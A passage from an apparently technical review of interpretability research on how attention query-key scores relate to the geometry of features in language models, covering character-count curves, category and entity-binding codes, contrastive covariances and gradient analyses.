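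The way Haiku computes the count may also add to the curvature. In the first layer, several heads attend to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over recent tokens. Each head writes along roughly one direction, but the heads switch at different points in the line, so the sum of their outputs changes direction as the line grows. Five such heads are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Gurnee and colleagues see this arrangement as a way to produce curvature that the model needs, but the curvature could equally be a side effect of a convenient way to count.

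### The count curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurements on several families of open models, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The table gives the best linear probe in each model, the variance that three principal components explain at the probe's layer, and how often the model predicted a newline where one was due.

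| Model | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.74 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size |

GPT-2 is the clearest exception to the pattern, with a clean helix for token position but only a weak and irregular code for character count. Even its largest version rarely predicts the line breaks. Pythia-410m is much smaller than that version but predicts them far better, and T-Tech attributes the gap to differences in the training text. GPT-2 also uses query-key attention, so that attention is not enough to produce the curve for character count. Probes decode the count about equally well from the two Pythia models, but the models' accuracy on line breaks differs by 28 points, so a count can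 be decodable without being of much use to the model.

In the stronger models, the first two components complete a full circle about every 155 characters, close to the maximum line length of 150. This may reflect the method more than the models, because principal components of a smooth curve tend to be slow waves that fit the measured range. A different line length might therefore have given a different period. T-Tech did not examine the heads that read the curve.

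Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether the helix matters in Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting its three dimensions at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while deleting three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained the model to move its layer-5 vectors towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct outputs. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after standard fine-tuning on line breaks.

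These results suggest that a better helix helps, but most of the improvement must have come from changes outside the helix's three dimensions. Standard fine-tuning, which worked best, hardly changed the helix. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the original vectors and 73% after standard fine-tuning, compared with 93% after the training that targeted the shape. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9.

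### The same comparison in a second model

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes the closest match to the boundary heads. The three researchers, two of whom also worked on the Haiku study, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length, such as ten words, that end in a given word. By copying vectors between prompts with different target lengths, they found that layer 18 is the last layer where the model uses the target length stored in the prompt. Three heads in that layer read it. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end, so their combined output grows as the target approaches.

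The same heads also operate when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third string will have the same length, and it stores that length at the delimiter that ends each string. Replacing the vectors at these delimiters with ones from a prompt with shorter strings made the model end the third string early, near the shorter length.

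For strings of 5 to 49 characters, the keys at the delimiters lie on a curve, and so do the queries at successive positions in the third string. Two of the three heads match each position to about the same target length, while the other matches early positions to longer targets. The similarities show the same ringing as in Haiku. The three heads in this model share one set of keys, so any difference in what they match must come from their queries. This fits the theory, which describes several linear readings of a single curve. However, Dunefsky and colleagues did not alter the curve's shape, so their work doesn't show whether the heads need that shape.

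They also searched a large body of text for places where the heads' output signals that an end is near. Examples include the last words of tweets quoted in news articles, the end of 64-character hashes and the edges of cells in text tables. They chose these examples by hand, so we can't tell how much of what the heads do is counting down.

### When the curve forms in training

Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines of one fixed width. The count curve appeared in a fairly sudden transition, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the count's subspace had no effect before the transition, but did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape.

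The attention weights changed along only a few directions during the transition. This links the curve to attention but does not establish whether the changes helped to write the count or to read it. Because the width is the same in every document, this model does not need to rotate one curve onto another to compare the count with the width. Its curve must therefore have some other cause, such as the need for resolution or the way the model adds up characters.

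### Brackets, indentation, tables and the size of numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in five other quantities, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the vectors for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance. They also gave each head a twist score, which is 0 if W_Q preserves the relative distances between the values and increases the more W_Q changes those distances.

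| Quantity | Values | Components needed | Highest twist score (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | – |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 2–3 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.80 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.72 |

The size of numbers most clearly failed to follow the pattern. Linear probes partly predicted it, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new text, but the averages followed no clear order. Qwen3-4B's heads strongly rearranged these averages without putting them in order. For indentation, the same model's most active heads preserved the order, as Haiku's boundary heads do. The Gemma models rearranged indentation much less.

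One component is enough for bracket depth and table columns, but this is weak evidence for a curve. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while the vector for depth 0 differs from them, so the single component may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. Probes for bracket depth also reached only 53% to 57% accuracy on new tokens, compared with at least 99% on the tokens used to fit them.

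Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity gets a clean one-dimensional code when the model can compute it from the token itself, and a more complicated code when it has to combine information from several positions. I doubt this explains the difference, because the same bracket can appear at any depth, and a column number depends on the separators before it.

The query-key account doesn't explain the measurements any better. To match a closing bracket with its partner, a head might have to single out one depth among several, which requires a curve or separate directions, while comparing numbers by size needs only a line. The measurements fit neither expectation, but they don't refute the account. Bassi and Tomar did not identify which heads use these quantities, and the twist score uses only the queries, so it can't show whether a head's score depends on a difference between two values.

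The choice of labels and range may also have hidden some curves. Grouping numbers by powers of ten gives 10 and 99 the same label, but another Qwen model represents individual numbers on a curve. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues did find ringing and the baseball-seam shape for the rows and columns of larger tables.

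## Do categories and entity bindings follow it?

Attention often has to match features that can't be subtracted from one another, such as when it finds the fruit in a shopping list. Based on the seven-category example, a head that scores all matches equally and all mismatches equally should use a separate direction for almost every category. To check this in a trained head, researchers have to count the directions that a single feature uses.

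### Counting the directions one feature uses

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare two kinds of query-key pair. In matched pairs, the feature has the same value on both sides, as when a request for fruit meets the word "apple". In mismatched pairs, the values differ. For each pair, they multiply every coordinate of the query q by every coordinate of the key k, which gives the matrix qkᵀ. They average these matrices over each kind of pair and subtract:

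$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{T} \mid \text{matched}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{T} \mid \text{mismatched}\big]$$

They call the result a contrastive covariance. The keys' other features are the same in both kinds of pair, so their effects cancel. The feature's rank is the number of singular values needed for their squares to add up to 99% of the total. The corresponding singular vectors give the feature's directions in query space and key space.

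Suppose the first coordinate of every query and key stores a yes-or-no feature as +1 or −1, and the second stores an unrelated feature. The product of the two first coordinates is always 1 in matched pairs and −1 in mismatched pairs, while the other three products average to zero in both. Subtracting the mismatched matrix of average products from the matched one leaves a 2 in the top-left cell and zeros elsewhere, so the feature has rank 1.

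Now suppose a feature has n equally common values, with an average query q_a and an average key k_a for each value a. If everything else cancels, algebra gives

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_a (q_a - \bar q)(k_a - \bar k)^{T}$$

where the bars mark averages over all values. The rank therefore counts the directions along which queries and keys change together. For a feature with nine values, the layouts from earlier would give these ranks:

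| Layout of queries and keys | Rank |
|---|---|
| Line | 1 |
| Parabola, with keys (j, j²) and queries (2i, −1) | 1 |
| Circle | 2 |
| A separate direction for each value | 8 |

A low rank rules out a separate direction for each value, but it doesn't identify a shape. The parabola, for example, has rank 1 because only one coordinate of its queries changes.

### A head with known features

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a single attention head that they trained themselves. The head receives 16 candidate vectors, each carrying two hidden features and a label. It also receives a selector vector, which has the same feature values as one of the candidates, and must output that candidate's label. In one version of the task, each feature is a list of signs, such as (1, −1, 1), and fixed random matrices turn the lists into vectors with 32 coordinates. Heads trained on this version reached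 99% accuracy.

When the two features together had fewer signs than the head had dimensions, the method recovered the number of signs in each. In one head, a feature with three signs appeared as the eight corners of a cube, and queries and keys fell in the same clusters. The researchers then swapped two keys' coordinates in both recovered subspaces, and all the attention moved from one candidate to the other.

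The method failed when the features needed more dimensions than the head had, for example with two features of five signs each and a head dimension of 8. The head then represented both features in shared directions, which is called superposition, and the method recovered the wrong ranks. Heads in language models may do the same, since they read many features through 64 or 128 dimensions. Lee and colleagues did not determine how often this happens.

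The head easily matched the corners of the cube, which is neither a line nor a circle. But the researchers fixed the layout of the input vectors and trained only the head, so the experiment doesn't show which layout a full model would learn.

### Categories in list-filtering heads

For categories, Lee and colleagues used filter heads, which Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had found in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and described in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. When a prompt gives a list and then asks for the fruit in it, these heads attend to the fruit.

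Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit into one that asked for a vehicle from a different list. In 86% of cases, the model then chose the fruit from the new list. They copied the queries before rotary encoding was applied, so the copied vectors held the request without the positional rotation.

The same heads also worked for professions (84%), but less well for the countries of landmarks (58%) and people's nationalities (50%), and hardly at all for rhymes (4%). One explanation is that the meaning of list items is available to these heads from the items' vectors, but their sound is not. But the researchers found these heads using object categories, so other heads might handle rhymes.

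The heads also had little effect when the question came before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result in the item's vector as a "match" or "no match" flag. A later head needs only one direction to read this flag, whatever the category. As in the exclusive-or case, an earlier layer computes the property that attention needs. So the layout that attention requires can depend on the order of the prompt.

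In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues selected the three heads that most favoured the requested items. They computed a contrastive covariance for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), and all five covariances had rank 1.

That result is close to automatic. In the covariance for fruit, every query asks for fruit. If the rest of the query varies independently of the keys, the covariance is roughly

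$$\Delta C_{\text{fruit}} \approx q_{\text{fruit}}\,(k_{\text{fruit}} - k_{\text{other}})^{T}$$

This is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank 1 regardless of how the categories are arranged. A covariance that pooled all five categories and let the request vary would be a better test. Its rank could be as high as 4, the rank expected if each category had its own direction.

The arrangement of the categories is more informative. Within the subspace spanned by the five directions, queries and keys form clusters by category, and the two sets mirror each other. When Lee and colleagues extended the analysis to 13 categories, related ones lay close together, such as countries near cities and states, and animals near birds. If the heads had scored all mismatches alike, the categories would have been equally far apart, up to a linear transformation. The clusters seem to be arranged by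 similarity of meaning rather than along a line, around a circle or in unrelated directions.

To test whether the heads use this subspace, the researchers swapped the subspace coordinates of items from different categories. Much of the attention moved to the new item, and far less moved when they swapped coordinates in five random dimensions instead. Some attention stayed on the original item in both cases, so these heads also use features that the method missed.

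### Binding by order and by word

Binding is the problem of keeping track of which things in a text belong together. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to link Bob to Thailand before it can say that he lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that LLaMA and Pythia models do this by adding matching vectors to the two members of each pair:

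$$\text{entity} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{attribute} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the words themselves, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) mark them as members of the k-th pair. In LLaMA-30B, Feng and Steinhardt exchanged only the marks of the two countries. Accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now assigned each person the other's city. Exchanging the people's marks as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

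Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotary positions of two people's names until they had traded places, and the answers hardly changed, so the marks are not token positions. A year later, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found that the marks follow an order. As Steele, Wen and Han (2026) summarise it in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a low-dimensional part of an entity's vector encodes whether it came first, second or third, and changing that part links the entity to a different attribute.

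Lee and colleagues looked for this code inside attention heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of nine objects in nine lettered boxes and asked which box held a given object. They found nine heads that attended to the correct box often enough to study. The table shows the pairs they compared and the ranks they usually found, with the categories for reference.

| Feature | Key in a matched pair | Key in a mismatched pair | Rank |
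|---|---|---|---|
| Category | An item of the requested category | An item of another category | 1 for each category |
| Order of mention | The box at the same place in the list as the object in question | A box at another place | 2 or 3 |
| Word identity | The box of the object in question | The box of an object named in an altered question | 9 or 10 |

The rank for order is informative here because the place of the queried object varied from prompt to prompt. Nine separate directions would have given a rank of 8, so the heads use a more compact code. It is less clear whether that code is a line or a curve. The question always named the same object, so the matched box was always that object's box, and one of the two or three directions could reflect the word instead of its place. However, in the plotted head, order varied along two principal components, which would not happen if the code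 were a straight line.

Word identity has no natural order and uses many more directions. But the rank levelled off as the researchers included more words, which suggests that words share about ten directions. This is consistent with the earlier result for random keys, which also needed far fewer coordinates than there were values.

Swapping two boxes' coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention between them, and swapping them in both moved most of it. The order subspace was computed from questions that named none of the test objects, so it is not specific to one word. Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could split it into a part from order, a part from word identity and a remainder. In their example, word identity contributed more than order, the order part wrongly favoured one of the boxes, and some of the score remained unexplained.

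### Why order is blurred and words are sharp

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied the same two routes, and a third, through the answers of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the original text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. They copied the residual-stream vector of the second text's last token into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each route then predicts a different answer:

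- The positional route leads to "jam", because Ann is second in the copied text and jam is second in the original.
- The lexical route leads to "ale", which belongs to Ann in the original.
- The reflexive route leads to "pie", because the copied vector points directly at the word that was the answer in its own text.

The reflexive route exists because tokens can't attend to later ones. For the question "Who loves tea?", Tim's vector can't contain "tea" because that word comes after his name, so an earlier step has to find Tim and create a pointer to him.

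In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the positional route determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other middle answers came from neighbouring positions. The positional signal was spread broadly around the right position, while the lexical and reflexive signals each peaked sharply on a single item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a simple formula, with a bell curve for position. In Gemma-2-2B, its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with a single peak at the right position scored 0.44, worse than assigning every item the same probability.

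These shapes fit the ranks that Lee and colleagues found. Order needs few directions because a few slow waves can form a broad hump, while sharp peaks on many words need more. The convex-hull condition may explain why order works best at the ends, because it favours the end values of a line or a gently bent curve. This connection is only plausible, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced a whole vector and measured the final answer, which depends on many heads.

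Of the features in this group, order of mention most resembles token position, but the theorem about shift-invariant scores applies to it only loosely. The width of the hump changes along the list, so the signal depends on more than the difference between two places. The task doesn't require shift invariance either. To match the third object with the third box, a head needs its highest score where the two places are equal. It doesn't need to attend two places back from an arbitrary starting point, so no linear map has to turn the code for each place into the code for the place a fixed distance away.

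### Which pairs of features produce a score

Contrastive covariances require researchers to choose a feature in advance. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid this by using sparse autoencoders to split each residual-stream vector into features. If the attending token contains features u_a with strengths α_a, and the attended token contains features v_b with strengths β_b, the dot product of query and key is

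$$\sum_{a,b} \alpha_a\,\beta_b\; u_a^{T}\,W_Q^{T}W_K\,v_b \;+\; \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and later has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". At the second "Mary", a feature for that name interacts with a feature on "Sue" for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms are weak. If the two interactions contribute 4 and 3, for example, the table of terms is

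| | Attended: token after "Mary" | Attended: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Attending: "Mary"** | 4 | 0 |
| **Attending: name of an aunt or uncle** | 0 | 3 |

This table has rank 2. A single head can therefore match several unrelated features at once and add up the results.

Kamath and colleagues tested a simpler case, in which Haiku continues "Aunt" with "Sally". In selected heads, they removed the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle from the keys at the first "Sally", without changing what the heads copied. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts, so it had used this feature to find "Sally".

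The two features in a pair need not be the same. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana", and others respond to a mismatch such as "red" and "banana". A head can therefore link any two directions that W_Q and W_K bring together. Attention depends on both the query and the key. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows that a query component for forms of "to be" can respond strongly without affecting attention, unless an earlier token activates a key component that fits it.

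Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, trace the matching directions back to the components that wrote them. Each time a head attends to a token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, without which it would not have done so. They find low-dimensional signals that some components write into the residual stream and particular attention heads later read. But this search favours small subspaces, and a signal that explains one prompt may be only part of a feature.

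### From the head back to the residual stream

Lee and colleagues apply a linear method to vectors that have already passed through W_Q and W_K. The method would find linear subspaces in any model, so finding them is not evidence that features are linear. The ranks, clusters and intervention results, however, could have turned out differently. They also imply that whatever separates fruits from vehicles in the head can be linearly decoded from the residual stream, because W_K is linear. This doesn't constrain the rest of the token's vector.

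The features that Kamath and colleagues use describe the residual stream itself, but sparse autoencoders also build every vector from directions. Experiments that move the vectors give better evidence about the layout. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the binding marks on two pairs with new ones from a plane spanned by the model's own marks. The model could answer questions with almost any two marks in the plane if they were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare the marks and that the query-key score measures the distance between them. If so, the two pairs need distinguishable points in the right subspace, whether those points lie on a line or a circle.

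A text can also require more than one index. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) describe a subspace with one direction for the entity index and another for the relation index, like the rows and columns of a table. The arrangement stayed much the same when they changed the words but kept the two indices.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) measures the order code in the residual stream in the most detail. Zhou gave models lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple", and studied the vector of the last token after a question about one of them. Zhou describes this vector as the sum of a part that depends on the text and an "address" that depends only on the fact's position in the list. The addresses explained 49% of the variation between questions in Llama-3.1-8B, 66% in Qwen2.5-7B and 29% in Gemma-3-4B.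 The identity of the person in the question explained none of it.

The code represents a fact's position in the list rather than the position of a name or token. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about cases like this, at least 96% of the vectors lay closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position. Zhou also added the average difference between two addresses to the vectors for questions about new lists. This made Llama answer with the intended fact in 36% of cases and Qwen in 84%, while random directions almost never worked.

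Zhou describes the addresses as low-rank, but most of these experiments used four facts, and the differences between four points can never span more than three dimensions. In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses form an ordered chain whose steps get shorter, so later facts are harder to tell apart. The shrinking steps rule out an evenly spaced line or circle. They could fit the exponential case, in which each step is a constant fraction of the one before, but Zhou did not test this.

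Zhou could also steer the model to a fact more often when that fact's address was farther from its nearest neighbour, and the first fact was the easiest to reach. This agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the positional signal is blurred in the middle of a list.

A low-dimensional code doesn't require an ordered feature, either. Steele and colleagues gave models sentences in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. A subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour the model reported, and a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, also controlled others, such as fiction. Paintings and beliefs have no natural order, so neither a difference nor a curve explains this code. The small number of dimensions is less surprising, because in each test the model had to distinguish reality from only one alternative, and a single direction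 can do that.

Zhou's measurements suggest that a model switches to the order code during training. After 5 billion training tokens, OLMo-2-7B's vectors for the questions were organised by the person named. By 42 billion tokens they were organised by order of mention, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly. In the heads that Lee and colleagues measured, matching by name takes more directions than matching by order, so narrow heads could favour such a switch. But Zhou did not identify which components read the code at either stage, and an order code is also useful to any other layer that has to keep facts apart.

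## Is this pressure separate from the output layer and from other linear readers?

Any layer can read an order code or a count curve from the residual stream, so its shape could have several causes. If query-key scores are one of them, they should push vectors in ways that the output layer and the other linear readers do not. Training moves vectors along gradients, so this difference should appear in the gradient that reaches a token's vector through a score.

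### The push from a score

Let L be the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Let e_i be the gradient of L with respect to a head's output at attending token i, the direction that raises the loss fastest. The head copies W_O W_V x_j from candidate j with weight α_ij. The dot product b_ij = e_i · W_O W_V x_j is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. If b_ij is negative, giving candidate j slightly more weight lowers the loss.

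Raising one score takes attention away from the other candidates, so a candidate has to help more than the average one. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the exact rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij}-\sum_k \alpha_{ik}b_{ik}\Big)$$

*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) reaches a rule of the same form from a different starting point. One more step leads to the residual stream. The score is a dot product of x_j with W_K^T W_Q x_i / √d_head, so the chain rule gives

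$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right|_{\text{scores}} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}\;\frac{W_K^{T}W_Q\,x_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The first factor is a single number, and the output layer and everything else after the head affect this term only through it. The second factor is a direction that depends only on the attending token and the head's weights.

In the earlier example, W_Q leaves its input unchanged and W_K has the rows (2, 0) and (1, −1). For an attending token at (1, 2), the direction is (4, −2)/√2, or about (2.83, −1.41). Candidates at (3, 1) and (2, −1) have equal scores, so each gets half of the attention. If b is −1 for the first and 1 for the second, the score gradients are −0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent then moves the first candidate along (1.41, −0.71) and the second the opposite way. Tripling both values of b would triple the steps, and swapping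 the two values would reverse the steps, but no change to the output layer could make the steps point along a different line.

With one attending token, the loss can change only the size and sign of the push. A second attending token at (0, 1) pushes along (1, −1)/√2, and the loss determines the weight of each push. Adding (4, −2) from the first token to −2 times (1, −1) from the second gives (2, 0), and other weights can give any other direction in the plane. So with many attending tokens, the loss influences the direction of the total push, but only within the directions that the queries make available, which all lie in a subspace of at most d_head dimensions.

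The push also depends causally on the loss. If every candidate's content is equally useful, all the score gradients are zero and the head exerts no push. The same loss also shapes W_Q, W_K and the attending tokens during training. The formula describes a single step, so a direction that is fixed during that step may result from earlier prediction errors.

For each attending token, the score gradients sum to zero across the candidates, as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out, so the head pushes candidates apart along its direction and never shifts them all together. The push fades once the right candidate has most of the attention. With two candidates, its strength is proportional to the product of their attention weights, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.014 when one candidate has 98.6%. The push doesn't favour even spacing or a smooth curve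 beyond what the head needs to select the right token.

### Other readers push in a similar way

Three other components read a token's vector linearly: the value path, the input weights of the MLP layers and, after the last layer, the unembedding. The table gives the gradient each sends back to x_j. In the MLP row, w_n is neuron n's input weight vector and h_n is the weighted sum the neuron computes. In the last row, c_y is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for the others.

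| Reader | Gradient with respect to x_j | What limits its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key score | Σ_i (∂L/∂s_ij) W_Kᵀ W_Q x_i / √d_head | W_K and the attending tokens |
| Value path | Σ_i α_ij (W_O W_V)ᵀ e_i | W_V |
| MLP layer | Σ_n (∂L/∂h_n) w_n | The neurons' input weights |
| Unembedding | Σ_y (P(y) − c_y) γ(y) | The unembedding vectors |

In every row, the loss determines the coefficients and the reader's weights determine the directions. For example, an MLP neuron pushes x_j only along w_n, regardless of the output layer. This separation of strength and direction is therefore common to all linear readers, not specific to attention scores.

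The scores differ from the other linear readers in that their directions come from other tokens and change with the text. The value path passes back more of the error than a score does. It returns the whole vector e_i through W_O W_V, while a score returns one number for each attending token. In the one-layer model that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, e_i is the output layer's error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, mapped back through the output matrix.

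A bigger difference lies in what each reader can do with a straight line. A head can't single out a count of 2 from 1 and 3 if the counts lie on a line, and neither can a single MLP neuron with the ReLU activation, which turns negative sums into zero. But an MLP layer can add several neurons together. For a count t, the sum

$$\max(0,\,t-1) - 2\max(0,\,t-2) + \max(0,\,t-3)$$

is 1 at t = 2 and 0 at every other whole number. A quantity that only MLP layers read can therefore stay on a line, even if they need to pick out a middle value. A head has no non-linear step between reading a candidate and scoring it, so it needs the curve in advance. This makes the demand for curvature a better candidate for a separate effect of attention than linear decodability, which all four readers demand.

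### A theorem about linear interfaces

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes the most general argument that linear readers cause linear features. Its theorem is that a feature a model decodes through a "linear interface" must occupy the same subspace in every context. The feature for France, for instance, should occupy the same subspace whether a text names the country or mentions the Eiffel Tower.

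They name two interfaces, the value path and the unembedding. They leave out query-key scores and warn that features that work through this kind of routing may not show the same invariance.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definition of a decodable feature. At least two contexts must share a value of the feature, and some fixed weighted sum of the interface's outputs must equal a function of that value in every context. Because the interface is linear, this sum is also a fixed weighted sum w · h of the residual-stream vector h. Two contexts with the same value must then have the same w · h, so the difference between their residual-stream vectors is orthogonal to w. The theorem assumes linear decodability and doesn't explain why a model would make a feature decodable.

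Nor does it determine the layout. With w = (1, 0), the parabola and the weekday circle both meet the definition.

Saurez and colleagues state that each vector splits in only one way into a part that carries the feature and a part at right angles to w. This is true only if the first part must lie along w. Otherwise, with w = (1, 0), the vector (3, 2) can be split into (3, 0) + (0, 2) or (3, 5) + (0, −3). The proof therefore shows that the feature is read along a fixed direction, but not that the model stores it in a fixed subspace.

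Query-key scores don't fit the definition because the weights on an attended vector change with the attending token. But W_K is the same in every context, so a head's scores can only use information about an attended token that lies in at most d_head fixed directions. This is true of any layout, including one-hot vectors.

The experiments with language models provide evidence about feature directions, but not about which linear readers shape them. In LLaMA3-8B, Saurez and colleagues compared each head's output for the name of a class, such as a class of animals, with its outputs for texts that express a class without naming it. On four datasets, the output for the name was closer to those for texts of its own class than to those for texts of other classes in 86% to 98% of heads. But a head's output has already passed through the value matrix, so the comparison can't separate the effect of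 that matrix from the layout of the residual stream.

### Replacing the linear output layer

In their most direct test, Saurez and colleagues removed one linear reader, the unembedding. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, where results wrap around like the hours on a clock, and replaced the unembedding with an MLP, which can decode its input non-linearly. They also trained a linear probe on the vectors that this MLP received, without letting the probe influence the model.

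The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while the linear probe reached about 20%. The embeddings were scattered, with none of the circular structure that transformers often develop for modular arithmetic. In some runs with other random seeds, the circles did appear and the linear probe succeeded.

The model had ordinary attention throughout, so attention with query-key scores does not by itself make an answer linearly decodable. This supports the view that a linear output layer matters. But part of the contrast is automatic, because if a model with an ordinary unembedding gets 95% of the answers right, a linear readout of its final vectors is already 95% accurate.

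The result is weaker evidence against the query-key account, which makes no prediction about the probed feature. That feature is the answer, represented in the vectors that go to the output after the last attention layer, so no head has to use it to find a token. The scattered embeddings are more relevant because attention does read them. But a model can do modular arithmetic without matching numbers to one another. It only has to bring the two numbers together at one position, and attention weights that don't depend on the numbers are enough for this. As the next experiment shows, a transformer with fixed attention weights learns modular addition perfectly.

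### Freezing the queries and keys

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with parts of the attention mechanism frozen at their random starting values. One version froze W_Q and W_K but trained everything else. Its attention weights still depended on the text, because the vectors entering those matrices could change. Another version, MixiT, replaced the attention weights with a fixed random table that does not depend on the text.

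The table shows accuracy on two tasks that require looking things up in the input, and prediction error on two text collections, measured in log perplexity. In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs and must recall the value for one key. In the chain task, it repeatedly finds the last occurrence of a token and moves to the token that followed it.

| Model | Retrieval | Chain | Error on Wikipedia text | Error on educational web text |
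|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.99% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen W_Q and W_K | 97.0% | 96.7% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| MixiT | 11.2% | 48.6% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

All three models scored 100% on modular addition. The model with frozen matrices solved the retrieval task with a familiar two-step mechanism, in which a first-layer head attended to the previous token and this let a second-layer head find the right value. Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer with random query and key matrices can approximate any continuous function of the text so far, over a bounded range of inputs.

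These results show that a model can adapt to heads whose W_Q and W_K are fixed. The gradient through the scores still reaches the embeddings and earlier layers, and its directions depend on these untrained matrices. If training moves the vectors until a random head selects the right token, then the head's fixed matrices have influenced the features. But training can also make use of random heads that already happen to be useful by adjusting their value matrices, and the accuracies don't distinguish this from a change in the features.

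The experiment can't show whether query-key scores cause linear features. The frozen scores are still bilinear, so the constraint on what a head can select remains. Dong and colleagues also compared performance, not the layout of features.

A useful next step would be to measure the features in these models. MixiT moves information between tokens but has no scores that depend on the tokens' vectors. If categories had the same layout in MixiT as in the other two models, the value path, MLP layers and output would be enough to explain that layout. Position codes would be harder to compare, because MixiT adds learned position vectors at the first layer, while the other two models use rotary encoding.

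### Sentiment

In trained models, the best evidence suggests that the value path uses the sentiment feature. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about two people who love or hate parties, followed by an invitation to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous.

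They froze the attention weights and replaced the value vectors of the phrases about parties with those from a story with the opposite preferences. This reduced the difference between the scores for "excited" and "nervous" by 75%. Replacing the value vectors at the commas alone reduced it by 37%, so the model had stored a summary of the sentiment there, even though commas have no sentiment of their own.

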